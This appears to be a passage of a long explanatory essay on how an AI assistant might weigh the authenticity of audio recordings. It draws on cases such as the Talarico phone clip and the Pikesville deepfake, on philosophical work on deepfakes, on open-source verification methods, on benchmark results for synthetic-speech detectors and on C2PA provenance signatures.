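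Sortor and Amacher were not anonymous, which complicates the simplest version of the argument. Naming a source adds little assurance unless that person also checks claims and has something to lose. Some evidence suggests that legal risk made a difference here. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026) describes leaked audio of Amacher discussing how conservative outlets had declined the story over legal concerns, which he had denied. Raw Story is a partisan site, and its evidence is another leaked recording. If its account is accurate, though, some publishers showed the caution that the case for curated records depends on.

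### Many reports of one clip

Critics object that many curated records can look like strong support even when they all rest on the same recording. On the day of the clip, *Bombshell Audio CONFIRMS Talarico's Stay at Mental Health Facility* (Margolis, 2026) presented it to readers of the conservative site PJ Media as proof. Townhall's *About That Audio of the James Talarico Phone Call* (2026) more cautiously suggested that the rumour now seemed to have a little more truth to it, and a Baltimore radio station's website reprinted that article. An assistant that counted publishers would have found three, but all three relied on the same phone call, and PJ Media and Townhall belong to the same company.

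Social media multiplied the effect. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports that a researcher identified 605 copied or near-identical posts on X, though the analysis found no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. Whether they were coordinated hardly matters to an assistant weighing the claim, because people who sincerely copy a post know no more than the person who wrote it.

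The call wasn't independent of the rumour either. Sortor's post credited Wren's earlier claims, and the caller still thought the hospital was in Hamilton, where Wren had wrongly placed it. Shared mistakes like this help trace sources, because two people who make the same unusual error probably got it from the same source. The caller was also trying to confirm a story he already had, and he apparently offered the woman the answer before she gave it.

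Careful outlets can make this mistake too. When Donald Trump gave a phone interview to the channel Real America's Voice, he sounded so odd that people online wondered whether the voice was AI. According to the editor's note on The Daily Beast's *Trump Phone Interview Was So Odd People Wrongly Thought It Was AI*, a reporter had texted with someone who claimed to be the channel's owner and to be investigating whether the call was a prank. The channel said this person was not the owner, and The Daily Beast removed the quotes. Insider had repeated them and also had to publish a correction, which Fox News quotes. Both newsrooms had relied on the same apparent impostor when they reported the doubts about the call.

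Defenders answer that an assistant should count original sources instead of articles, and that curated records make this easier. Insider's correction named The Daily Beast as its source, so a reader could trace the error back. Wikipedia has a similar rule for deciding whether a subject deserves an article. Under its notability guideline, several newspapers running the same story count as one source, and separate articles that restate the same information may not be independent either.

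An assistant would have to apply this to the debunkings too. Several fact-checks of the Talarico claim relied on the same short statement from the Lindner Center, so together they add less evidence than they seem to. The verdict is secure because the centre's statement, Talarico's public appearances in Austin and the footage from his home came from separate sources that didn't depend on each other.

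### Curators with reasons to get it wrong

Curators can also be biased. Margolis's headline, for example, presented a 47-second clip as confirmation, even though the article had a byline and appeared on an established website, PJ Media. An assistant that trusted any professional-looking article over a candidate's denial would have given the wrong answer on Sunday afternoon.

The best reply is to look for people who publish against their own side's interest. Neither Vespa nor Ortiz, the right-leaning influencer who apparently released the full call, had much political reason to cast doubt on the clip. Their doubts are more informative than those of Pennacchia, whose blog is openly hostile to the people who spread the story. An assistant can also look at how an outlet handles its mistakes, though a short list of corrections can mean that the outlet never admits errors.

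Speed is a more serious problem. Seven hours was fast, and it depended on a hospital taking what the Times called a "remarkable step". Hospitals usually avoid discussing who has been a patient, so the next candidate may not get a statement like that. In Pikesville the authorities took three months to clear Eiswert. Defenders can reply that "nobody reliable has confirmed this" is an honest answer in the meantime, and that it would have helped both men. But it would be much worse for someone with a genuine recording of abuse, because it gives the person on the tape the delay he wants.

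Sometimes the only institution that can confirm a recording is the one it incriminates. An assistant can prefer curators who aren't involved, but that helps only once they have something to report. On the morning after George Floyd's death, an assistant would have had to take the bystander's video seriously before any institution vouched for it.

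## The case for judging each item by its history

No institution had vouched for the bystander's video of George Floyd's death or the Pikesville clip when people first came across them. Both were raw recordings, but only the video was authentic. Curated records also vary in reliability. The Minneapolis police spokesman wrote his statement without watching the body-camera footage, whereas the Lindner Center could check its own patient records before denying that it had treated Talarico. People who favour judging each item by its history think "raw" and "curated" are poor guides to reliability, so they would have an assistant ask where a recording or report came from, who has handled it since, and what independent evidence supports it.

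### What a recording tells people once fakes are easy

The philosopher Don Fallis's account of evidence fits this position well, though he did not write about AI assistants. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he uses Brian Skyrms's theory of how signals carry information. On this theory, a video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence of the bribe only if such a video is more likely to exist when the bribe happened than when it didn't. The bigger the difference, the better the evidence. When convincing fakes were hard to make, a video of a bribe that never happened was very unlikely to exist, so viewers could learn a lot from a video of a bribe. When fakes are easy to make, such a video is more likely to exist, so viewers learn less even from an authentic one.

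Fallis compares this to mimicry among snakes, as Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. The venomous coral snake has bright warning colours, and some harmless king snakes look much like it. Where both live, the colours are a weaker sign of venom, although the coral snakes haven't changed. How much weaker depends on the observer, since an expert who can tell the two apart loses no information.

Fakes can therefore harm people who never believe one. Someone who happens to see only authentic clips will form true beliefs, but Fallis argues that these may not be knowledge if believing videos has become an unreliable habit. People who doubt every clip may avoid being fooled but miss a lot that is true. In an interview with Northeastern Global News, *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis said that people can no longer treat videos and photographs as "the gold standard".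 He advised asking who the source is and whether the content is plausible.

The same reasoning applies to written accounts. A news report is good evidence if it would probably not exist unless the event had happened, and Harris notes that the philosopher Peter Graham made a similar point about fraudulent news. An assistant can therefore ask how likely a clip, or the article that contradicts it, would be to exist if its content were false. The answer depends heavily on the item's history. An anonymous account could easily post a video of a bribe that never happened. The same video would be much less likely to be false if police had taken it from a camera at the scene and could account for it ever since.

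Harris adds that motive matters as well as technical ability. Suppose a politician's opponents plan to fake a video of her using a slur, then drop the plan because an authentic one turns up. No fake exists, but a viewer who believes the authentic video could easily have believed the fake instead. Harris concludes that the danger depends on how prone an environment is to contain convincing, relevant fakes. So a clip of a politician using a slur needs more checking than one of her uttering a platitude, even though both are equally easy to fake.

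*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* is more pessimistic. It argues that even if nearly all the videos people watch are authentic, their beliefs are unsafe when they could easily have watched one sophisticated fake, and that the same applies to audio. Harris would limit this to fakes that viewers were likely to encounter. He imagines a billionaire who fills remote bunkers with fake barns, which don't stop people elsewhere from recognising real ones. It is hard to tell which fakes a viewer was likely to encounter, but a clip's history helps, because a fake that could circulate in anonymous accounts might have little chance of entering a broadcaster's archive.

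Other philosophers think Fallis exaggerates the threat. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) accepts that fakes reduce the information in photographs and videos, but denies that the loss is serious. It points out that animal signals survive mimicry when sender and receiver share an interest, when faking the signal is difficult or takes a lot of resources, or when others punish cheats. Similar pressures keep most photographs reliable. The argument about difficulty is weaker now, at least for sound. In 2022 the paper could say that a convincing deepfake took considerable skill and a lot of material of the target, but free voice-cloning software now needs only seconds of speech. The other pressures still apply in some settings. A press photographer can lose a career over a fake, and relatives sending each other voice messages usually both want the truth. So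 an assistant should also ask whether the person who shared a clip would gain from deceiving people and would face consequences if caught.

### How investigators check an audio clip

Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can find or obtain, such as social media posts and satellite images. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) sets out a detailed method for them in its *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, including examining the source, the file and the content, and checking that the three are consistent. Newsroom verification desks do much the same. The steps below are in a sensible order, though a late discovery often sends investigators back to the start.

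Investigators first save what they find, because posts disappear. OHCHR's minimum for court evidence is the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. Investigators should also calculate a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The hash can show that the file hasn't changed since they collected it, but not what happened to it before then.

Then they look for the earliest copy. OHCHR advises calling it the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier one or shared it by email or in a private group. The Instagram post made the Pikesville clip famous, but police traced it to Darien through a copy emailed to three teachers.

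The next step is to contact whoever posted that copy. This person may not have made the recording, so investigators ask how the poster got it and try to trace it back to someone who was there. They also read the account's older posts to check, for example, that someone who claims to be reporting from a country seems to be there. They look into the person's affiliations and funding too, and an Amnesty International checklist reproduced by Advocacy Assembly also includes the person's motivation for sharing the material.

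If the source cooperates, investigators ask for the original file. SWGDE, a working group that writes guidance for digital forensics examiners, tells them to ask whether a submitted recording is the purported original and to request the original if it isn't. An original may include metadata about when and how it was made, as well as the minutes before and after a short clip. It also gives acoustic experts better material, and some files carry a signed record of their history.

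Missing metadata is weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem. OsloMet's *Case*, a Norwegian university's study of the Pikesville recording, suggests that someone who deliberately removes metadata may be hiding something. But OHCHR points out that social media platforms routinely convert uploaded files, which can strip their metadata. Investigators would need to show that a person removed it on purpose, and even then the person might have had a good reason.

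The time and place of an audio clip are harder to check than those of a photograph. In a photograph, investigators can match buildings to a map and estimate the time of day from the length of the shadows. Silas Jonathan, who leads digital investigations at the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, said in an April 2025 webinar that it is "difficult to verify what you cannot see", as Chijioke (2025) reports in *Tips and tools for conducting forensic audio investigations*. With audio, investigators have to rely on clues such as the names people use, the events they mention and any announcements in the background. They can compare these with independent facts, such as the weather that day or where the supposed speaker was.

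The way people talk can also be a clue. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake played a supposed recording of Joe Biden to several native speakers of American English, who immediately noticed a wrong vowel in "patriot". The guide also describes a recording that Israel's government released in October 2023 as a conversation between Hamas members about the explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza. Arab journalists doubted the dialect and accents, and Britain's Channel 4 News concluded that the recording was not legitimate. A government's name on a recording is part of its history, but it can't replace the original file or an explanation of how the government got it. Speech can also mislead investigators. The guide warns that a real person may sound unnatural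 when reading a script under extreme pressure, as hostages often do.

Finally, investigators look for a second recording or another witness, and they need to check that it is independent of the clip. If the conversation never took place, there will be no second recording, and GIJN notes that newsrooms can't prove a negative. But they can sometimes find out who made the fake. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. NBC News traced the audio to a magician who said that a consultant for a rival Democratic campaign had paid him. He said the audio took him less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1.

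An AI assistant with web access can do some of this work by searching for earlier copies, comparing dates and noticing when several articles rely on the same recording. It usually can't interview a source or demand an original file, but it can find out whether a reporter has done so, and it can ask a user who uploads a clip where it came from. OHCHR expects investigators to report gaps and uncertainties that could affect their findings, and an assistant could do the same. For example, it could say that a reporter has the full file but nobody else on the call has confirmed it, which is more informative than calling the clip "probably authentic".

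### Too slow, and too dependent on judgement

Critics object that people often need an answer before anyone can finish these checks. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake two-minute recording appeared in which an opposition leader and the journalist Monika Tódová supposedly discussed how to rig the vote. According to GIJN, it came out just before a two-day period when the law restricted campaigning and limited how the media could debunk the clip. Tódová had dismissed it as unbelievable, but friends told her that their college-educated colleagues believed it. GIJN says the clip helped swing the election, which is hard to establish from a single result. Even if it didn't, a careful check finished a week later would have been too late for voters.

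Defenders can reply that an assistant doesn't have to finish every check before speaking. In the Slovak case, it could have told voters early on that the clip had no known source and had appeared at a suspicious time. It could also have reported any public denial of the conversation by Tódová. Such a denial would have been relevant but not decisive, because a journalist who had helped rig an election would deny it too.

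Harris discusses the faster method of relying on channels that have earned trust. He compares it to letting children collect Halloween sweets only from houses the family knows, and admits that people who do this will miss true information that appears elsewhere. An assistant that has no time to investigate and goes by the publisher's reputation does nearly what it would do under a policy of putting curated records first. Judging items by their history therefore still requires a default, at least for the first few hours.

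The method also depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) says of open-source investigation that the possibilities are infinite, "But so are the mistakes." Two competent investigators could disagree about how much a source's political motive should count. A forger can also invent a history, with a plausible source and a story about how the recording was made. The Daily Beast's reporter tried to check the strange Trump interview with someone connected to the channel, but that person was apparently an impostor. A simple ranking of evidence is easier to predict and audit. An assistant that judges items individually can recover some of that advantage by telling users which facts it relied on, so they can dispute them.

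### Witnesses who have to stay anonymous

The second objection is that this method favours people and institutions that can document themselves. A broadcaster has archives, original files and staff who can explain them, while someone who secretly records a violent official may have one phone and a good reason to delete the file after sending it. OHCHR warns investigators that the material available online is unequal across groups.

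A witness who fears arrest may try to stay anonymous by opening a new account, stripping the metadata and passing the recording through a private group. A forger would do the same. An assistant that marks down every clip with an unknown source will often be right about forgeries, but it will also discount recordings from some of the people who take the greatest risks to document abuse.

OHCHR says that knowing who made an item is helpful but generally not critical, because investigators can authenticate it in other ways. For example, a video from an unknown person may show a recognisable street and match someone else's footage. These methods work less well for a secret recording of a private conversation, which may contain nothing that identifies the place, and the only other witness may be the person it incriminates.

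A witness can also reveal their identity to an investigator without revealing it to the public. OHCHR tells investigators to consider leaving out details that could endanger sources or witnesses, and to explain any redactions or gaps. An assistant could then rely on the investigator's statement that they had spoken to the person who made the recording and examined the original file. The curated record would supply the history that the raw recording lacks. But this works only if the witness can find a trustworthy investigator whom the public also trusts.

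Expert help is scarce. The human rights group WITNESS set up a pilot project, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, with about 40 experts in 15 teams to examine suspicious clips, but it could handle only a limited number. Its manager, Shirin Anlen, told GIJN that it mostly worked with fact-checkers and local journalists who had little access to detection tools, and was less likely to take requests from outlets as well equipped as The New York Times. Four of the six high-impact cases it investigated in depth were audio fakes. WITNESS's executive director, Sam Gregory, is concerned that journalists now have to prove that properly sourced, verified recordings are real. Proving this would be even harder for a witness without a newsroom.

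An assistant can at least avoid treating a missing history as proof of forgery. Fallis's account explains when the gap should count against a clip. If someone claims to have recorded a public speech but won't say where they stood or share the file, that is suspicious, because a person who really recorded it could normally do both. But if the recording shows a prison guard beating a detainee, an honest witness would have as much reason as a forger to hide, so the lack of a name is weak evidence either way. The assistant would still need other evidence before telling a user that the beating happened, but it shouldn't say the recording is probably fake just because it is anonymous.

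## Can people or software tell synthetic speech from real speech?

When the person who made a recording has to stay anonymous, an assistant may have little evidence except the sound. People are poor at telling whether a short clip of speech is synthetic. Software usually does better, but a detector that makes almost no errors on one collection of clips can misclassify a third of another.

### What listeners can hear

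Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. They played clips one at a time to 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The clips averaged about five seconds, and half were real. Listeners got 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones right, where guessing would get 50%. They called about a third of the real voices synthetic, which is a false alarm in the terms used for detection software, and about two-fifths of the clones real, which is a miss.

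Another 304 people, who weren't told that some voices might be AI-generated, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. That fell to 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just agreeing to everything. A witness's recognition of a voice, such as Walburn's in the 2026 dispute over a recorded phone call, is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. But these listeners were hearing strangers, and someone who knows the speaker may do better.

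The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) describes a study that could help answer that question. Participants, many of whom have presumably known the actor's voice for years, will compare genuine recordings of him with an AI replica that ElevenLabs made under licence. The researchers, from York and Southampton, also want to find linguistic features that distinguish fake speech from real speech. They had no results when the university announced the project in August 2026. Even once they do, a study of one very famous voice won't show how well teachers can recognise their own principal's voice.

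Listeners did even worse in an experiment reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people in the UK heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers, each reading one sentence. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. When 50 new listeners also heard 40 synthetic voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular, they called the clones human 70% of the time and the real voices human 72% of the time.

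These listeners may have done so badly partly because Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and synthetic speech. They did this so that listeners couldn't rely on obvious flaws, but it probably also removed some signs of a real speaker. In the American study, the six recordings that every listener judged correctly were all real. Five were unscripted, and the six contained plenty of mouth clicks and "ums".

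Unscripted speech seems easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracy of 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted clips, and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the experiment was too small to separate the effect of length from the effect of speaking without a script. The researchers suggest that someone who suspects a phone call should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. Listeners can't do this with a recording, and a forger can choose to release only a short, polished clip.

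Listeners often rely on the wrong clues. Many in the American study mentioned background noise, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. The least accurate fifth of listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection. Missing breaths were a good clue in the Pikesville case, but software that can generate a sigh on request can presumably generate breath sounds too.

So far, training has done little to help people detect synthetic speech. Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training* (2023) reports that more than 500 people in a University College London study caught 73% of speech deepfakes, and that training made little difference. A newer study, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, found that after brief training listeners' brains responded differently to synthetic and real voices, although the listeners still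 couldn't tell them apart. The researchers hope that better training could teach people to use this difference, which may be possible, but the experiment doesn't show how.

Good fakes also make people doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real recordings in two experiments. Listeners called these recordings human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic synthetic voices, which were fairly easy to spot, but 62% of the time when they were mixed with voice clones. Listeners in the second experiment were probably doubting their own judgment. Someone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording could benefit from the same doubt.

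These figures probably overstate how well people who come across a clip today can tell whether it is real. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, and the American study came out in March 2025, so neither used the free cloning models of 2026. Participants judging whether a voice was real were also listening closely for fakes, which people scrolling through a feed usually are not. An assistant should treat a user's report that a clip sounds exactly like the person as weak evidence that it is authentic. A report that the voice sounds robotic is also only weak evidence that it is fake, since listeners thought the same of a third of the real voices.

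### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most current detectors start with a large speech model trained on ordinary recordings. Singh and colleagues describe a common choice, XLS-R, which was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, without transcripts. The model converts each short slice of a clip into a list of numbers, called features, that represent how it sounds. A smaller program, the classifier, combines the features into a single score. Developers train the classifier on many clips labelled real or synthetic until synthetic clips tend to score high and real ones low. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the detector labels every clip above it synthetic. In *DetectZoo*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) also describe detectors that skip the speech model and look for tiny irregularities directly in the sound wave.

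A detector learns whatever separates the real clips from the synthetic ones in its training data. That could be a trace that all voice cloning leaves, a quirk of one generator, or something irrelevant, such as the microphones used for the real clips. Developers can't easily tell which until they test the detector on clips from other sources.

A detector flags a clip as synthetic when the clip's score exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines how errors divide between false alarms and misses. Suppose a detector scores ten genuine clips and ten synthetic ones from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. One genuine clip scores above 0.5, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. Three synthetic clips score below it, so the miss rate is 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches one more synthetic clip but also flags one more genuine clip, which makes both rates 20%. Researchers call this matching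 rate the equal error rate and often use it to compare detectors because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

But anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold before knowing which clips are fake. Suppose that on a new set of clips every genuine recording scores 0.7 and every fake scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them perfectly, so the equal error rate is zero. If the user has left the threshold at 0.5, though, the detector will label every clip synthetic.

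Something like this happens in practice. Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, tested a leading academic detector on several collections with its threshold kept at 0.5. It was 86.8% accurate on fakes of scripted studio speech, but 50.1% accurate on SpoofCeleb, a collection with more realistic recording conditions. Its other scores on SpoofCeleb are about what a detector would get by giving nearly every clip the same label. All three researchers did this work at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, and they used the academic detector as a baseline for their own method. Still, other researchers have found the same kind of large drop in accuracy.

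### From the benchmark to real clips

Researchers have known about this gap for years. Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which detectors with 99% accuracy on the standard benchmark had equal error rates above 50% on outside clips, which is no better than guessing. In 2024 another team built a more realistic test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, from fakes that had circulated that year. It had 56.5 hours of audio, and audio detectors scored about half as high on it, by a common measure, as they had on earlier benchmarks. The test is now two years old, but detectors still perform poorly on it. The academic detector that Chou and colleagues tried was right on exactly half of its clips.

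Newer comparisons show how much results can depend on the collection. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detectors with 25 others, whose figures come from a 2025 leaderboard. The table shows equal error rates, in percent, for some of these detectors.

| Detector | In-the-Wild | FakeOrReal | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | ADD 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
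| MoLEx | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 6.33 | 31.94 |
| SpeakSure | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 15.14 |
| Resemble 3B | 1.35 | 2.34 | 2.53 | 3.02 | 9.96 |
| Cui and colleagues, basic version | 4.36 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.94 |
| Cui and colleagues, full version | 3.14 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.87 |

The detector MoLEx misclassifies about three in 10,000 clips from the In-the-Wild dataset, but about one in three from ADD 2022, a set of Mandarin speech from a research competition. Its In-the-Wild result alone would therefore be misleading. Cui and colleagues suspect that such detectors rely on faint high-frequency traces that noise or compression can destroy.

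The researchers' own detector has the best average, at 1.51%, which they credit to two additions. One adapts how much detail the detector keeps from each clip, and the other adds deliberately confusing changes during training. The additions help, but the detector already gets 2.94% on ADD 2022 without them, so most of its lead over MoLEx there probably comes from something else, perhaps training on about 709,000 clips in English and Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the other developers used different or undisclosed training data. All five test sets are also several years old, so the 1.51% average is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle voices from this year's generators.

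The best recent evidence on how detectors handle unfamiliar generators comes from a competition described in *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Teams could train on speech from 20 generators and then faced 27 new kinds of fake, including output from recent systems such as CosyVoice3 and IndexTTS2. The organisers scored each detector on how well it handled both real and fake clips, with 100% for a perfect result. Their strongest baseline scored 99.70% on generators it had trained on but 76.73% in the final test, where the winning team scored 90.71%.

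These averages hide differences between generators. The top five teams caught nearly all the clips from most of the new generators, but on average only 73% of those from the hardest, BigVGAN, which dates from 2022. BigVGAN is a vocoder, a program that turns a compact description of speech into sound. If the description comes from a real recording, the output keeps the speaker's timing and intonation, which may be why detectors struggled. Such a clip could contain exactly what the person said, so correctly labeling it synthetic wouldn't prove that the words were invented.

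Forgers can also hide a fake by playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it again. The top five teams caught 83% of one set of replayed fakes and 87% of another, even though several had trained for this trick. Replaying a fake requires no technical skill, and a supposedly secret recording is likely to sound as though someone made it from across a room anyway.

Errors on genuine recordings are more worrying for an assistant that might call someone's real evidence fake. Each of the five teams' detectors labelled at least 20% of the clips in 3D-Speaker, a collection of real speech, as fake. The fifth-placed detector labelled 83% of them fake. It was good at catching fakes largely because it was biased towards labelling any clip fake. The detectors also did poorly on real speech that the organisers had collected with smart glasses, phones and in-car systems, the sort of equipment people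 use to make recordings that later matter.

Taking a majority vote of several detectors may not help. A vote of the top five would have scored 88.94%, slightly below the winner alone, because the weaker systems outvoted it. Picking the right detector for each clip would have raised the score to 97.39%, so the five detectors' mistakes differ quite a lot, but a user with one suspicious clip doesn't know which detector to pick.

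The competition's rules limited what teams could train on, so a company with more data might do better. Singh and colleagues, who work for the detection company UncovAI, report that their own product separated real speech almost perfectly from the output of three recent generators. The open detectors they tried had different weaknesses. One built on Whisper did poorly on a generator that works like a language model, while another handled that kind of generator but did worse on a different design. UncovAI's result is encouraging, but the company sells the product it tested, and three generators are a small sample.

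### Phone lines, noise and less-studied languages

Synthetic speech should be particularly hard to detect in phone calls. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that the traces vocoders leave are concentrated between 4 and 8 kilohertz. Traditional phone audio takes 8,000 samples a second, which can't represent anything above 4 kilohertz, so a detector that depends on the higher band has no signal to analyse. The AT-ADD organisers reduced some of their clips to this quality, but they mixed this with changes of speed and volume and did not report separate scores, so the results don't show how much phone audio alone reduces accuracy.

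This is another reason to discount the amateur detector checks on the Talarico phone call. Nobody could judge how reliable the software's result was without knowing how often it flags real phone calls as synthetic.

Noise makes detectors less accurate, though the effect was modest in one test. Cui and colleagues added background noise to clips and changed their speed and volume. The equal error rate of a basic detector rose from 1.19% to 3.57%, and with the researchers' special training it rose from 0.91% to 2.44%. Training the detector on the same distortions made it worse, even on clean clips. But the leading AT-ADD teams used similar training, so how developers apply the distortions probably matters a great deal.

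Detectors are less accurate on languages they had little or no training on, but the difference is fairly small. Cui and colleagues trained a detector on English and Chinese. Its equal error rate was about 1% on those languages and 3.91% to 5.65% on Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean. Xie and colleagues scored competition entries separately on 58 languages. The top five teams averaged 81.7% on languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8% on those with at least 1,000, while the winner scored 90.2% and 91.8%. The competition supplied too little speech in 36 other languages to score them separately, so these results don't show how well detection works for those languages.

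### Asking a general AI model to listen

Some AI models accept audio directly, so a user might upload a clip and ask whether it is fake. Chou and colleagues found that general audio models, asked without preparation, tended to give the same answer for every clip. When first shown labelled examples, the models did no better than chance. The same glitch would also appear in a model's output as evidence that a clip was genuine or that it was synthetic, depending on which conclusion the model had to support.

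The researchers then tried a more elaborate method. For each clip in a library of examples, the model wrote reasons for thinking it real and reasons for thinking it fake. The researchers then gave it the right answer, and it identified which reasons had been misleading. For each new clip, the system found the ten library clips that sounded most like it and gave the model those examples and its earlier notes. If a new clip resembled studio speech, the system sent it to an ordinary detector instead.

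With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised accuracy on SpoofCeleb from the academic detector's 50.1% to 66.8%. On Deepfake-Eval-2024 it reached only 55.0%, and on one set of scripted studio fakes it scored 59.3%, against 80.0% for the ordinary detector. Half of the library also came from the collection under test, an advantage that an assistant wouldn't have with a clip from an unknown source. Google's current models are newer and may do better. But the AT-ADD organisers trained two general audio models specially for the task, and both scored about 68%, well below the strongest conventional baseline.

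A model's explanation can also be convincing and wrong. In one example from Chou and colleagues, the model labeled a fake voice as real, and its explanation cited a natural intake of breath. In another, it labeled a real voice as fake because the clip had no lip smacks or swallowing. Users may well trust such an explanation more than a bare score. Until a developer has measured how often its model gets this right, the model shouldn't offer its impression of a voice as evidence. It would do better to run a dedicated detector and report how that detector performs on similar clips.

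### What an expert examiner adds

Detecting synthetic speech is a different task from forensic examination. Under the AT-ADD rules, a clip is fake only if a neural network generated the speech, and compressing the clip or changing its speed doesn't change the label. A clip that a forger spliced together from real sentences would therefore count as real. A detector that labeled it real would be correct under those rules, but it wouldn't help the person on the recording.

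The Pikesville clip shows what an examiner can add. The charging papers cited an expert who had found traces of AI-generated content. But Catalin Grigoras wrote in his report to the court, which the lawyer Berman quotes, that AI tools had left no traces of a synthetic voice in the signal. If the report was right, software that looked only for such traces might have judged the clip real. Grigoras could still tell from other features, such as its breaks, that it was not an original recording. An examiner can also explain which conclusions the available copy won't support. Such work depends much less on knowing which generator a forger used, but it takes time, and an assistant will usually have to look for an examiner's published findings instead of commissioning its own.

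Hany Farid, who builds forensic tools, is cautious about what they can do. In 2025 he, Barrington and Cooper wrote that modern techniques beat human listeners at distinguishing some characteristics of real and AI-generated voices, but that these techniques mostly work after the fact, not during a call. They added that any tool for screening calls would need "exceedingly high accuracy" to avoid false alarms and a false sense of security. An assistant judging a recording faces less time pressure but needs the same accuracy, because a false alarm could discredit an honest witness.

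### Will detectors catch up?

Detectors can improve quickly when developers train them on newer fakes. Singh and colleagues describe 2024 research on generators that build speech from compressed audio codes. Detectors trained on these fakes had an average equal error rate 41.4% lower than detectors trained only on older, vocoder-based fakes. The AT-ADD winner beat the baseline by 14 points without any examples from the new generators, and human listeners have shown no comparable improvement.

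In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) argue that detectors should be updated continuously. Their company, BitMind, draws on an open competition that rewards some participants for generating fakes and others for catching them. The organisers refresh the test clips about every four hours. Miyachi and Uys measured progress by how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Over successive versions, this rose from 84.2% to 90.2% on pictures from generators that the oldest version had never trained on, and from 86.4% to 93.6% on video. The study doesn't cover sound, but there is no obvious reason the same approach couldn't work for voices.

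Miyachi and Uys's results also show that a detector with a good average score can still miss most fakes when false alarms must be rare. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, their detector scored 82.2% by this measure, slightly better than the best commercial rival they cite. But when they set the threshold so that only 1% of genuine videos would raise a false alarm, it caught just 24% of the fakes. They were evaluating their own product and deserve credit for publishing this result. How much a warning from the detector should count depends on how common fakes are among the clips it checks.

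Better training doesn't remove a forger's main advantages. A forger can run a clip through publicly available detectors, discard the versions they catch, and release one that passes. Replaying that version through a loudspeaker may make it even harder to detect. The detector's developers see the clip only after its release. Even if they need just a few days to respond, a clip can spread within hours, as the Pikesville one did.

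False alarms on genuine recordings may be harder to fix than missed fakes. Developers can generate as many new fakes as they like, but Chou and colleagues point out that real-world speech is hard to collect because of privacy, and varies greatly from call centres to social media. A detector could therefore catch fakes from every new generator and still label a frightened person's genuine recording from inside a coat pocket as fake.

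## What a C2PA signature on a recording proves

A detector has to estimate a recording's origin from its sound. If the recorder attaches a signed history when it makes the file, anyone can check that history later without analysing the sound. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Apps usually show this history, or provenance, to users as Content Credentials. A valid credential is good evidence that a particular device or program signed the file and that the sound hasn't changed since. It doesn't establish that the words are true, or even that a live person spoke them.

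### One recording, from microphone to validator

Suppose a reporter records a council meeting with an app that supports C2PA and saves it as a WAV audio file. The app calculates a hash of the sound, a short code of the kind investigators use to check that a file hasn't changed. A crude hash would add up the numbers that represent the sound. If those numbers were 3, 7 and 5, the total would be 15, and changing the 7 to an 8 would make it 16. But a forger could swap the 3 and the 7 without changing the total. Real hash functions detect swaps too, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

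Next, the app collects statements about the recording, which C2PA calls assertions. One might name the device, another the time, and another the action that produced the file, in this case creation. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, separates statements the signer makes from statements the software only gathered. The hash is also part of an assertion, and it ties the others to this recording.

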